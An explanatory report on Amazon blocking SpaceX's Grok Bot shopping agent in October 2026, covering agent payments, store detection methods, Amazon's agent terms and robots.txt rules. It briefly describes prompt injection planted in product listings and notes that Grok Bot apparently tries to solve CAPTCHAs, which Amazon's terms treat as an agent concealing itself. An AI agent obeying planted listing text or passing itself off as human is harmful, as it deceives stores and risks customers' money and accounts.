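# Amazon's block on SpaceX's Grok Bot shopping agent, October 2026

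## What an AI shopping agent does and what Grok Bot is

A shopping agent is AI software that searches for goods, fills a cart and places orders on a person's behalf, whereas a chatbot might only recommend a product and link to it. Some stores run their own agents. A third-party agent belongs to another company, and the store may not want it there. Grok Bot, the personal AI agent of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a third-party agent when it shops on Amazon. In mid-October 2026, its users reported that Amazon was refusing its orders.

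### One purchase, from request to return

Suppose a customer asks an agent for a water-jug filter that costs less than $30 and will arrive by Friday. In Grok Bot, a check called Auto Review screens each action before the agent takes it. Most actions go ahead, but some produce a card in the chat that lets the user allow or deny them. Users can also write a standing rule that makes the agent ask first. *Approvals, security, and privacy*, a help page from SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok Bot, advises users to set explicit limits on purchases.

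The agent then searches the store's pages and compares listings, usually without needing a password. Each page request includes a network address and a user agent string, the label a browser or bot sends to identify its software. Agents skip banners and lifestyle photographs and look for prices, stock levels and specifications, according to *AI shopping assistants*, a guide for retailers from the payments company Stripe, and a customer using an agent is less likely to look at other products than one who browses the store directly.

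The search also exposes the agent to strangers' text, which may contain prompt injection. This is text planted in a page or message that an AI agent mistakes for an instruction, and a product listing is an obvious place to plant it. SpaceXAI tells users that Auto Review does not treat words from a web page or an email as the user's own request. That helps, but Auto Review uses a model that can make mistakes, and SpaceXAI also recommends narrow permissions.

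To log in and order from a customer's existing account, the agent needs credentials, meaning the passwords, login tokens and card details that give access to the customer's account or money. Grok Bot first tries Vault, its own store of saved logins and cards, then a connected password manager such as 1Password, and then asks the user through a masked form. According to SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps*, the software fills these values into the page without showing them to the model. If the store emails a one-time code, the agent can read it from a connected mailbox. The user has to handle passkeys and any CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from bots) that the agent fails. The browser then stays signed in, and since all of a user's Bots share one browser, each of them can use the session. The store sees a login to the customer's account, possibly from a machine it doesn't recognize.

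To place an order, the agent needs a delivery address, which it takes from the account or the user. It also needs a card or wallet to pay with, but doesn't always have to hold one itself. Many stores keep a customer's card on file, so an agent signed in to the account can spend money with it. At those stores, login is a greater concern than checkout.

The store then confirms the order on screen and by email, and the agent reports back. The order is in the customer's name and may contain nothing that shows who or what placed it.

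If the filter is the wrong size, the agent can arrange the return. 财联社's *亚马逊封禁AI代理Grok Bot 马斯克快速回应* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service, lists returns among the jobs Grok Bot does on shopping sites. The agent needs the signed-in account again and the order details, and somebody still has to post the parcel. An approval given earlier does not undo a finished purchase. Some payment services offer limited protection. Stripe's consumer wallet, Link, includes 90 days of purchase protection on eligible transactions with certain merchants, The Paypers reported. It is otherwise unclear who pays for an agent's mistake, which is why Musk's October promise to reimburse Grok Bot's users drew attention.

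### Three routes into a store

An agent can work inside the customer's own browser. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that compares prices and can sign in to a user's Amazon account to buy things, according to *亚马逊，Agent最严厉的父亲* (2026), from the Chinese technology column 字母榜. The requests come from the customer's own connection, often in a browser where the customer has already signed in, so to the store they look much like the customer shopping alone.

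The agent can also use a browser on the AI company's servers, which lets it keep shopping after the customer closes their laptop. The visit then reaches the store from a data centre. The remote browser doesn't start out signed in to the customer's accounts, so the customer has to provide a login or sign in there.

An agent can also shop through an interface built for agents, without using the store's web pages. The store, or a company that handles its sales, lets outside software query the catalogue and place orders directly. Stripe, for example, announced a partnership with Google that lets businesses sell inside Google's AI Mode and its Gemini app, after similar deals with OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. The store agrees to this access beforehand and can set terms.

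Grok Bot combines these methods. Cursor, the coding-tool company that SpaceX agreed to buy in June 2026, says in its launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot*, that the agent uses connectors and MCP where they exist and "computer use everywhere else". MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for linking AI models to outside tools. Computer use means that the model operates a screen by clicking and typing. For a store with no connector, the agent therefore uses a browser on a remote machine. According to Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, each user's work runs on a dedicated virtual computer in Cursor's cloud, and the phone and desktop apps are only for chat, review and approvals. A separate feature lets the agent run commands on the user's own computer, with permission.

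### How a store recognises an agent, and where it can stop one

The easiest way for a store to spot a shopping agent is to look for its name in the user agent string, a label that software sends with its requests. The label is self-declared, so a missing name proves little. Agents whose makers want stores to recognise them can use a cryptographic signature, which is stronger evidence. *Link CLI*, an entry in the bot directory of Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, shows that Stripe's payment tool for agents signs its requests this way so that a site can verify where they came from.

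Network addresses give another clue, since few people shop from a data centre. SpaceXAI's *Frequently asked questions* says that some sites block traffic from cloud computers, and that Grok Bot then hands the step to its user. A store can also look at behaviour, such as how fast a visitor clicks or whether they go straight from search to checkout. Account history can help too. It is unusual for a customer who has ordered from one home for years to sign in from a server, and more unusual still for a thousand such customers to have identical setups. Behaviour and account history can only show that a visitor is probably an agent, so a store that relies on them will sometimes block a person.

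A store that detects an agent can block it at several points. If the store refuses to serve it pages, the agent can't even compare prices. If the store blocks it at login, the agent can still browse the public catalogue but can't get into the customer's account. At checkout, the store can let the agent fill a cart but decline the order or require the customer to confirm it personally. The most severe option is to act against the customer's account, with a warning or suspension for breaking the store's terms. Amazon's terms are its Conditions of Use, the contract customers accept when they use the store.

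Websites can also use robots.txt, an older and gentler tool. It is a public file that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. AI Crawler Check, a small web tool, gives a two-line example, "User-agent: Grok" followed by "Disallow: /", which tells a crawler of that name to stay off the whole site. It appears alongside a server rule that returns an error to any visitor whose user agent string contains the word "Grok". The robots.txt entry works only if the bot's operator chooses to honour it. The server rule blocks the bot whether or not the operator agrees, but only if the bot identifies itself as Grok.

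That example concerns a crawler that gathers training data, whereas Grok Bot is a shopping agent, which reads a page to serve one customer's request. Cloudflare's *Bots* also puts training crawlers in a separate class, for software that permanently absorbs a site's content into a model. It is debatable whether a file written for crawlers should bind a shopping agent.

### Grok Bot and the company behind it

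Grok Bot comes out of two acquisitions. SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it had bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok, as O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press. Musk said in May that xAI would cease to be a separate company, and in July it took the name SpaceXAI, according to ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s xAI Officially Rebrands as SpaceXAI* (2026). In between, SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion in shares for Anysphere, which makes Cursor, as TNW's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work* describes. As a result, Grok Bot is a SpaceX product that carries the Grok name, runs in Cursor's cloud and requires a Cursor account.

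By November the company's FAQ was attributing the Grok chat app to "SpaceXSI", without explanation. SI presumably stands for "Super Intelligence", SpaceX's name for its AI division.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) announced the product on 11 August 2026 as a beta for subscribers to three expensive plans. Its examples were agents for office work that update sales records, process invoices or reproduce software bugs. Webull (2026), a brokerage's news page, gave the prices as $120 a month for each team seat and $200 for individuals. SpaceX had widened access to Grok Bot by November, when it had no subscription of its own and came with the Premium, Super and Ultra tiers of The X Subscription, as well as with older paid Cursor plans.

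Grok Bot runs on more than one model. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* noted at launch that the company did not seem to disclose which models the product used. According to the product's later FAQ, the software picks a model for each task, either SpaceX's own or one from an outside provider. The FAQ mentions Opus 5.5, from SpaceX's competitor Anthropic. Users can neither choose the model nor see which one handled a request. When Grok Bot opens a store's page, the model reading it may well be another company's.

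SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts on 20 October that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users by early October, twice the September figure. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports this number and her remark that businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers. There is no figure for how many of these users shop with it.

The growth is expensive because an agent works through many steps where a chatbot gives one answer, and each step uses computing power that a fixed subscription may not cover. On 1 November a user complained to Musk that their weekly allowance had run out four days early. Musk answered that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". SpaceX also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and it cannot lease out the capacity that Grok Bot uses. Musk has nonetheless told analysts that Grok Bot may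 eventually use most of the division's computing power.

### Paying with Grok Bot

Grok Bot can pay in several ways, which differ in what the model can see and when the user has to approve. The most convenient is a card saved in Vault. In Grok Bot app chats, the agent can see that card's number and security code because it types them in at checkout, and SpaceXAI states that it does so without asking for approval each time. The company advises users who want to approve every payment not to save the card. They can instead enter it in a masked form when the agent needs it, and the number then goes into the page without passing through the model.

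The agent can also pay with a connected wallet: X Money, Shop Pay (for stores that run on Shopify's software) or Stripe's Link. Stripe confirms that Link helps power Grok Bot's payments. The user first gives the agent access to a Link account. The agent then shops up to the checkout and sends Link a spend request. A sample request in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* is for a $35 book and lists the seller's name and web address, the item and quantity, and the status "pending_approval". The user confirms the request with a passkey, a face scan or a fingerprint, according to Link's help pages.

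How the wallet then pays depends on the store. Stripe explains this most fully for Muse, Meta's personal agent, which uses the same wallet. If a store accepts Link, the wallet pays with the customer's saved method. Otherwise, it issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase, and the agent never sees the real card. Hill's *Giving agents the ability to pay* presents the one-time card as part of the wallet's general design, so Grok Bot's version probably works the same way. Link also lets customers approve a budget for the agent to spend within, instead of approving each purchase.

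The method that made news in October was crude by comparison. A user posted that Grok Bot had booked a flight using just a photo of a credit card sent in the chat. According to 字母榜, the idea was the user's, and Musk responded by promising that SpaceX would cover losses from wrong purchases or leaked card details. His response neither recommended sending card photos nor warned against it.

In writing, SpaceXAI advises the opposite, telling users under one heading to keep passwords and payment details out of the chat. The page is dated 23 November, so users in October may have had different guidance. Sending a photo of a card also differs less from storing the card in Vault than it seems to, since the model can read the number either way. But the photo puts the card into the conversation history, which SpaceXAI stores separately from the agent's computer and which remains after a user deletes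 the files there. The photo also shows a number that works at any store up to the card's limit, whereas a thief who got one of Link's single-use cards could spend very little.

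## Amazon's refusal of Grok Bot orders, 15 October 2026

At 1:57 a.m. New York time on 15 October, Musk replied to a post by a user who had booked a flight by sending Grok Bot a photo of a credit card. He promised that SpaceX would pay for the bot's mistakes. By 9 a.m., users on X were saying that Amazon had stopped taking Grok Bot's orders, and Musk was talking about starting a rival store.

### The order of events

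The pledge was posted on X at 05:57 UTC and the remark about a rival at 12:53 UTC, just under seven hours later. These times are calculated from the post numbers in two links. *Empresa de Musk promete reembolsar quem tiver compras erradas feitas pelo Grok* (2026), a report from the Brazilian news site Jornal 24 Horas, links to the pledge, and *Elon Musk hints at launching Amazon competitor* (Mullick, 2026) links to the remark. Dividing a post's number by 4,194,304 (2²²) and dropping the remainder gives its time of posting in milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010.

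字母榜 dates the first screenshot of the block to 15 October but doesn't give an hour. It probably went up before 12:53 UTC that day, because the post that Musk quoted at that time already mentions his advice to send the bot to a different store, and 字母榜 presents that advice as his answer to the screenshot. If the Chinese column used Beijing time, 15 October began at 16:00 UTC on the 14th. That leaves a window of about 21 hours in which the screenshot could have appeared, either before or after the pledge.

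Jornal 24 Horas' report on the pledge mentions that Amazon had cut off this kind of agent, but it links to a story about Meta's Muse and doesn't mention Grok Bot. This is weak evidence that news of the Grok Bot block had not spread far when the pledge first made headlines. But users could have been getting the warning for days before anyone posted it.

Even if the pledge did come first, that wouldn't show that it caused the block. Musk was replying to someone who had bought a flight, and his post doesn't mention Amazon. His two posts came at about 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. in Seattle, where Amazon has its head office. Amazon could have reacted overnight, but it would have had to act quickly. It also already had a policy it could apply. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) describes how Amazon used its Conditions of Use to block Muse in September. Grok Bot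 also placed orders for customers, so it was an obvious candidate for a similar block, whatever Musk posted.

### What users saw

According to 字母榜, the user with the screenshot had asked Grok Bot to buy something on Amazon when a warning appeared. *Elon Musk, Amazon'a rakip bir girişim başlatma fikrini gündeme getirdi* (2026), a report from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, gives the warning in Turkish. It translates roughly as a warning that continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates the Conditions of Use that Amazon's customers have accepted. 字母榜's Chinese version is much the same.

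The warning refers to customers in the third person, at least in the Turkish text, which suggests it was meant for the agent or the company behind it rather than the customer whose order had just failed. The word "continued" could mean that Amazon had already told SpaceX to keep Grok Bot away, but it could equally be stock wording for any agent that Amazon's systems detect during a visit.

Reports differ on how much of Amazon the bot could no longer use. 字母榜 writes that the user's Grok Bot could not access the site at all, while Anadolu Ajansı and 财联社 mention only orders. Both could be right if Amazon blocked the purchase first and then the whole session, or if it restricted some users more than others. If only ordering failed, customers could still use the bot to find products.

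*Is Elon Musk About to Create the Next Amazon?* (Duprey, 2026) attributes the post that Musk quoted to @thecsguy, who wrote that Amazon was "blocking grok @bots from ordering" and that one of their own bots "only handles my amazon returns". Anadolu Ajansı reports the rest of the post, in which the user said they were watching the situation closely because of the returns bot, asked whether others would change stores for their bot, and suggested to Musk that it was time for an "X Shop".

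The user does not report a failed return or a refused order of their own. 字母榜's retelling goes a little further and describes the user as at a loss over what to do with the returns bot, but the original reads more like someone passing on news and worrying about what comes next. It also shows that Grok Bot had been of some use on Amazon before the block, since the user would not have kept a bot for Amazon returns if it couldn't sign in.

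The first-hand public evidence is therefore mostly one screenshot. Anadolu Ajansı reports that users in general were getting the warning, which is probably true given how many people use Grok Bot, but nobody has published a count of affected users. It is also unclear whether every Grok Bot user who tried Amazon that day got the warning, or whether Amazon's stores outside the United States also showed it.

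### How Amazon may have recognised the bot

Amazon's systems had evidently classed the visitor as an AI agent, since the warning uses that term and a general bot check would more likely have produced a CAPTCHA or an error page. The warning doesn't show that they had identified Grok Bot in particular, as neither the Turkish nor the Chinese version includes the product's name. Amazon may have been blocking shopping agents in general, although users described it as a block on Grok Bot.

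The simplest explanation would be that the bot's browser gave its name in the user agent string, but it is unclear whether it does. Amazon could also plausibly have recognized the network address, since Grok Bot normally browses from Cursor's cloud. But an address alone wouldn't distinguish an AI agent from a person using a remote desktop, so Amazon either had other evidence or claimed more in its warning than it knew.

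Amazon's systems can mistake people for bots. Android Authority's *Amazon's fight against data-scraping bots is hiding reviews from real users* (2026) reports that in August shoppers could see only a few reviews per product. Amazon confirmed that it had been flagging real people as bots while trying to stop AI crawlers from copying reviews, and a spokesperson said it had restored their access. An ordinary shopper's browser doesn't identify itself as a bot, so Amazon was presumably using some other signal to flag these visitors. The system that protects reviews may be unrelated to the one that refused Grok Bot's orders.

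Someone could narrow this down by making the same purchase twice from the same Amazon account, once with Grok Bot's cloud browser and once with a browser on their own computer. If the warning appeared only with the cloud browser, the network address would be the likely trigger. No one seems to have published such a test, and the second attempt might break Amazon's rules, which forbid agents to get around a block.

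### The warning and the Conditions of Use

Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), in the version dated 30 May 2025, contain two passages that could apply to Grok Bot. The more general one, the customer's licence to use the store, covers "personal and non-commercial use" and excludes "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as well as collecting and using product listings, descriptions or prices. This seems aimed at companies that copy the catalogue. A shopping agent also reads listings and prices, but only to help one customer buy something, and it is arguable whether that counts as data gathering.

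The other passage, a section headed "Agents", fits Grok Bot much better. It defines an agent as any software or service that "takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or entity, or on their instructions. Grok Bot clearly qualifies, even when users approve each purchase, since "semi-autonomous" would cover that. The section applies to anyone who uses an agent on Amazon or who allows, enables or causes its deployment, which on its face includes both the customer and SpaceX.

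Agents have to meet four technical requirements:

- They must put the label "Agent/[agent name]" in the user agent string of every request.
- They must not conceal that they are agents, for example by imitating the speed of human typing or by completing CAPTCHAs.
- They must answer truthfully when a question or prompt tests whether they are human.
- They must not circumvent any measure that Amazon uses to block or limit agents.

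Meeting all four requirements does not give an agent a right to use the store. Amazon can ask an agent to stay away, after which the agent may not use the store at all. It may also limit any agent's access at its "sole discretion", including by technical means.

The section includes no procedure for getting permission, and Amazon doesn't ask agents to register or apply. As written, an agent that labels itself and follows the rules can use the store until Amazon objects. It is therefore unclear from the warning why Amazon considered Grok Bot "unauthorized." The bot may have failed to identify itself or broken another technical rule. Amazon may have asked SpaceX to stop. Or Amazon may have used its discretion to keep the bot out, which it could do even if the bot had done nothing wrong.

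Grok Bot's ordinary handling of CAPTCHAs seems hard to reconcile with Amazon's agent rules. According to SpaceXAI's help pages, the agent hands a CAPTCHA to the user if it fails to solve it, which suggests that it tries first. Amazon lists completing a CAPTCHA as an example of concealment, whether or not the customer consents. This does not establish that Grok Bot ever encountered a CAPTCHA on Amazon. The rules also don't obviously prohibit the bot from handing a blocked step to its user, because a person is then doing the shopping.

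These rules predate Grok Bot, which came out on 11 August 2026, more than fourteen months after the date on the version of the Conditions that contains the agent section. ConductAtlas' *Amazon Conditions of Use* (2026), a page from a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that the Conditions still carried the May 2025 date on 21 June 2026. The changes it detected that day were to the page's header and menus.

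Amazon then issued a version dated 14 August 2026, three days after Grok Bot's launch. Despite the timing, the important change that ConductAtlas recorded was about disputes and had nothing to do with agents. Its copy of that version, saved on 14 September, still bars agents unless they identify themselves "at all times" and refers to the technical requirements. ConductAtlas last checked the page successfully at 00:10 UTC on 14 October, about 30 hours before Musk's pledge, and lists no newer version. The agent rules that users had accepted on 15 October were therefore almost certainly not new.

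The change to disputes does affect anyone who wants to challenge the block. Under the 2025 version, a customer with a complaint had to go to court in King County, Washington, without a jury. According to ConductAtlas' record of the change, most disputes now go to individual arbitration run by JAMS, a private arbitration company, and only after a formal claim and a 60-day negotiation. Customers also give up class actions, which would otherwise be the natural way for many people with small losses to sue together. There is an exception for small claims courts. (An automatically generated summary on the same page still describes the old court rule, so the details deserve some caution.)

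The Conditions also put most of the risk on the customer. Customers must keep their passwords confidential, restrict access to their accounts and accept responsibility for everything that happens under them. Amazon can refuse service, cancel orders or close an account at its sole discretion. The October reports mention no closed accounts, but the warning is based on terms that customers accepted. A customer who keeps sending the bot to Amazon risks losing an account that may hold years of orders and digital purchases.

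By October, relying on its terms was also legally safer for Amazon. In August, an appeals court had weakened Amazon's case against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US federal law against accessing computers without authorization. But the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) told retailers that the ruling left them room to enforce their own terms.

### Amazon's silence and the reasons others supplied

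Amazon does not appear to have explained publicly why it refused Grok Bot's orders. None of the reports by Anadolu Ajansı, Mullick, 财联社, 字母榜 and Duprey, published between 15 and 22 October, quotes the company on Grok Bot. The closest thing to a statement is the on-screen warning, which gives a rule but doesn't explain the reason for it.

Several reports fill the gap with Amazon's earlier complaints to the press about Muse, which were that Meta hadn't notified it, that the agent didn't identify itself and that the way it handled customers' credentials was risky. Mullick makes clear that these complaints are about Muse. 财联社 does too, but it places them beside the Grok Bot story in a way that suggests they apply to Grok Bot as well. It's reasonable to guess that Amazon has similar worries about both agents. The guess is strongest for identification, because the Conditions require it of every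 agent. It is weaker for credentials, because the two products store and use them differently and Amazon may not know how Grok Bot does it.

Others saw a personal feud, which may have drawn readers to the story but isn't needed to explain the block. 财联社 opens with a new conflict between Musk and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, then describes their competition in rockets and satellite internet. Mullick also discusses the rivalry. Bezos no longer runs Amazon, whose chief executive is Andy Jassy, and the company had already acted against Perplexity and Meta, neither of which is Musk's. 字母榜 makes this point and concludes that Amazon wasn't singling Musk out.

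财联社's report also contains a more serious error, stating that Amazon has sued over Google's and OpenAI's AI assistants as well as Perplexity's Comet. Of these three companies, Amazon has sued only Perplexity, and it used blocking rules against the other two. Modern Retail (2025) reported in November 2025 that Amazon had added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the agent with which ChatGPT fetches live information, having already blocked OpenAI's training crawler. 字母榜 likewise lists OpenAI's and Google's agents among those disallowed in Amazon's robots.txt file. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) has a headline that mentions plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents but no lawsuits. The error makes Amazon appear to take every AI company to court, when it has mostly used blocks and its own terms, which cost far less than a lawsuit and don't need a judge's approval.

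The same report has Spotify, the music service, welcoming AI agents to all its online stores in September. It evidently means Shopify.

### What Musk's pledge covers

Musk promised in one sentence that if Grok Bot "makes a mistake with a purchase or leaks your card", then "SpaceX will make you whole". In brackets straight after the words about leaked cards, he added that this has "never happened yet". He may have meant only that no card had leaked, or also that the bot had never bought the wrong thing. The second claim would be hard to believe of any shopping agent with hundreds of thousands of users.

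To make someone whole normally means to restore them to their position before the loss, which is a generous standard, but Musk didn't say how to claim. Jornal 24 Horas found nothing about the policy in Grok's terms of use at the time and no reports of anyone receiving compensation. It also noted that Musk hadn't explained whether there would be limits, or whether SpaceX would replace money stolen by fraudsters using leaked data. However, the newspaper overstated the policy in its opening sentence by saying that mistakes would lead to an immediate refund, as Musk's post gives no timetable.

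What the pledge covers depends on what counts as a mistake. The customer in the earlier example wants a water-jug filter for under $30. If the agent orders a $300 filter, or ten filters, the pledge plainly applies. If it orders the wrong size because the customer never named the jug, SpaceX could reasonably say that the customer's instruction was at fault. A misleading product listing is a harder case, because a careful person might have bought the same thing. If someone plants an instruction in a listing that tricks the agent into an extra purchase, the agent has made a mistake, but that person has also committed fraud. The customer would surely expect SpaceX to pay, but the post leaves this unclear.

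The clause about cards is also narrow, because it mentions only a card. If the agent leaked an Amazon login instead, a thief could order goods on the customer's saved card without seeing its number, and that probably would not count as leaking a card. It is also unclear whether the promise would cover a card photo leaked from the chat history, even though the user Musk was replying to had paid by sharing such a photo in the chat.

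Musk's pledge covered mistaken purchases and leaked cards, but not refused orders, the main problem for customers on 15 October. He also hadn't offered to compensate customers if Amazon closed their accounts, in which case they could lose access to things worth far more than one order.

The pledge does even less for a store. Amazon's complaints about Muse involved consent, identification and credentials, and any large store might raise the same ones against Grok Bot, though Amazon hasn't publicly done so. SpaceX made its promise to its own users, so the store gains no say over whether the agent may enter its site. A refund after the purchase also doesn't tell the store, during the visit, that it is dealing with software, so Grok Bot could break Amazon's labelling rule even if SpaceX compensated every customer in full.

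The pledge bears only on the objection about credentials. Customers who expect SpaceX to compensate them for a leaked card have less reason to blame the store, and SpaceX has a financial reason to prevent leaks. The pledge may also save the store trouble over wrong orders, since a customer who can claim from SpaceX might not dispute the charge with their bank. But the store would still have to process the return and deal with any stolen login. Compensation also comes after the harm, whereas a store worried about credentials wants to know beforehand who holds them and how.

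To address a store's concerns, SpaceX would instead have to promise to label Grok Bot's requests, as Amazon's Conditions require, and to keep the agent away from stores that ask. It could also offer to cover the store's own losses from mistaken orders. None of this is technically difficult, but labelling would make Grok Bot very easy to block, and Amazon has kept the right to block it for any reason or none.

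### Shopping elsewhere, and the idea of a rival store

字母榜 reports that Musk first responded to the block by telling the user to have Grok Bot buy from other websites, where he said it could find similar goods for less. He doesn't seem to have offered any evidence that other sites are cheaper. The advice is reasonable for common products, since an agent can compare several shops in the time a person takes to open one. It doesn't help with the things that tie a customer to Amazon, or with returns, because goods bought on Amazon have to go back through Amazon.

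The suggestion of an "X Shop" came next. Mullick attributes the name to other users in the discussion, but the full text printed by Anadolu Ajansı shows that it was in the post Musk quoted. Musk commented, "Maybe we should start a competitor to Amazon", with a thinking-face emoji. Mullick, citing Investing.com, notes that he didn't adopt the name or add any details.

字母榜 called the remark an offhand comment with no product plan behind it. 财联社 thought it might hint at a real e-commerce platform or just be a dig at Amazon. Duprey said it could be hyperbole but took the possibility of a platform seriously, because Musk has started companies before to get round an obstacle. Duprey also pointed to SpaceX's $100 billion in cash and to AI revenue that more than tripled in a year.

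SpaceX's money is less impressive next to its existing spending. By Duprey's own figures, SpaceX made a net loss of $541 million in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $18.37 billion on capital investment, mostly computing for AI. Its revenue that quarter was $7.81 billion. Amazon's was $200.61 billion, about 26 times as much, although that includes its cloud business. Unnamed experts cited by Anadolu Ajansı thought that a store backed by Musk's companies could compete with Amazon, but that a workable alternative would need more than an AI interface. Mullick notes that Amazon has merchants, warehouses and a delivery service as well as a website.

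The project's difficulty depends on what Musk would build. Mullick sketches three possibilities: a marketplace on X itself, a service that refers shoppers to independent shops, and an interface that lets agents find products and pay for them. The marketplace would be the most ambitious, because X would have to attract sellers and deal with fraud and refunds. An interface for agents would be far easier, and SpaceX already has part of it, the wallets that Grok Bot can pay with. The interface would compete with Amazon's product search, but other companies would still run the stores, warehouses and deliveries.

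Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, argued in a post on X, summarised by 财联社, that banning agents was the only thing he had seen that might let Amazon's competitors grow quickly. He reasoned that buying things is one of the main uses people want agents for, but that they don't currently want to use Amazon's agent for it. If Amazon keeps other agents out, he argued, customers who care about their agents will shop at stores that allow them.

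Musk was answering @thecsguy, but 财联社's report could suggest he was answering Graham, because it places Graham's post before Musk's remark and introduces Musk as the blunter of the two. Graham's argument was about Amazon's ban on agents in general, and he may have made it before anyone reported trouble with Grok Bot.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether customers would rather give up the agent or the store, at least for one purchase, when the two don't work together. Graham expects enough people to keep the agent. For now, customers seem likelier to choose the store in most cases, because going back to Amazon's website takes a few minutes, while leaving Amazon may mean slower delivery or a shop they don't know. Graham's claim that people don't want Amazon's own agent is also open to doubt. Jassy says hundreds of millions of customers have used it in the past year, although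 trying a tool that appears in the store's app doesn't mean they prefer it.

Graham's case gets stronger as agents take over more of the shopping. Someone who asks Grok Bot for one filter will notice if it can't reach Amazon and may order there directly, but someone who has handed over the whole weekly shop may never find out which stores the agent left out. Amazon would then lose sales because of its block, without the customer deciding to leave. @thecsguy is right to ask whether people would switch stores for their bot, but nobody has yet published sales figures or a survey of Grok Bot's users that would answer the question.

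When Duprey wrote on 22 October, the rival store had only been mentioned, and Musk had still not announced one by early December. There was also no sign by then that Amazon had let Grok Bot place orders again or that the two companies had reached an agreement.

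## Amazon's robots.txt rules against AI bots, 2025 to 2026

Amazon had been trying to keep AI companies' bots off its website, partly through its robots.txt file, for more than a year before it refused Grok Bot's orders. Amazon has said almost nothing about the file's entries, so most of their dates come from outsiders who noticed that the file had changed.

### How the list grew

In July 2025, The Information reported that Amazon had recently added robots.txt rules against Google's new AI agents. Earlier that year it had added restrictions on bots from Perplexity, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *Amazon Updates Code to Keep Out Google AI Shopping Tools* dates the report to 30 July, but there don't seem to be exact dates for the entries. According to MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents*, Jan Caerels, a search specialist at the travel company TUI,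 posted about the Google entries on LinkedIn, and Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, shared the post.

Kaziukėnas spotted the next two changes. On 21 August 2025, he pointed out six more AI crawlers in the file, including bots from Meta, Google, the Chinese technology company Huawei and the French AI company Mistral. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025) covered the change and noted that Walmart and eBay had added no such rules.

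In November he posted a screenshot of new rules for OpenAI's bots. Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (November 21, 2025) reports that Amazon added ChatGPT-User and OAI-SearchBot to the file, which already listed GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler. This is the best documented of the 2025 changes because Modern Retail checked the file itself.

Amazon changed the file before OpenAI launched Shopping Research, a ChatGPT feature that compares products, on 24 November. Modern Retail had reported the change three days earlier. TechRadar's *Amazon blocks ChatGPT's new shopping agent* wrongly puts the change after the launch. Amazon may have known that something like the feature was coming, but it wasn't reacting to the launch.

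The next detailed description of the file is based on a copy downloaded on 22 September 2026, which Manic examined. TwojePC's *Sklep zablokował agenta AI* (2026), a Polish article supplied by a search-marketing firm, reports that the file had 101 groups of rules, 100 of which disallowed a bot from the entire site. The bots listed included GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot and GoogleAgent-Shopping. The remaining group was presumably the general one, for visitors that the file doesn't name.

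Amazon didn't respond when Modern Retail asked about the August and November entries. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has spoken only about outside shopping agents in general. On an earnings call in autumn 2025, he said Amazon was talking to their makers and expected to find ways to partner with them, but that many agents got prices, delivery times and stock levels wrong. The ChatGPT-User rule could make that problem worse, because a bot that obeys it can't check the current price on Amazon's page.

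Jassy was still critical a year later, as Herrera (2026) reported that October in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*. In November, Jassy told a conference that Amazon had never ruled out admitting outside agents, according to *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026) from IT之家, a Chinese technology site. His two conditions were a good experience for customers, which he said agents did not yet provide, and a fair exchange of value between the companies.

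### Training, search and live requests

OpenAI uses a separate bot for each of three jobs, and Amazon's file names all three:

| Entry | What the bot does |
|---|---|
| GPTBot | Collects text that OpenAI may use to train models |
| OAI-SearchBot | Builds the index that ChatGPT searches for sources and products |
| ChatGPT-User | Fetches a live page when a user's question calls for one |

The GPTBot rule can keep new listings and reviews out of future training data if OpenAI honours it, but it doesn't affect copies that already exist. Kaziukėnas thought Amazon was too late to stop AI companies from training on its catalogue, because the data was already in the datasets that ChatGPT and others use.

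The rule against OAI-SearchBot has a more immediate drawback for Amazon. TwojePC cites OpenAI's guidance that a site which blocks this bot drops out of ChatGPT's search answers, although its address may still appear as a plain link. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a water-jug filter is therefore less likely to see Amazon's listing. Few shops seem willing to accept this. In the marketing firm's own survey of 282 Polish online shops, 48 blocked at least one AI bot. All 48 blocked a training bot, and only two also blocked a bot that indexes pages for an AI assistant.

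TwojePC also describes one large shop's visitor logs, posted on Reddit. Of 7,050 visits from ChatGPT to the shop's product pages, 92.8% went to pages that OAI-SearchBot had fetched earlier, and only 6.5% to pages that ChatGPT-User had fetched in the previous hour. The logs cover a single shop and can't prove which page ChatGPT used for an answer, but they suggest that the OAI-SearchBot entry does more than the other two to keep Amazon out of ChatGPT's recommendations.

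ChatGPT-User is the most like a shopping agent, because it visits pages on behalf of a particular person. Robots.txt is also weakest against this kind of bot, since the companies that run them say they may ignore the file when a user has asked for the page. Google similarly says in its robots.txt guide that the protocol doesn't apply to crawlers controlled by users. Amazon divides its own bots in much the same way, into Amazonbot, Amzn-SearchBot and Amzn-User. It warns website owners that Amzn-User, which fetches live pages to answer customers' questions, may not follow every robots.txt instruction.

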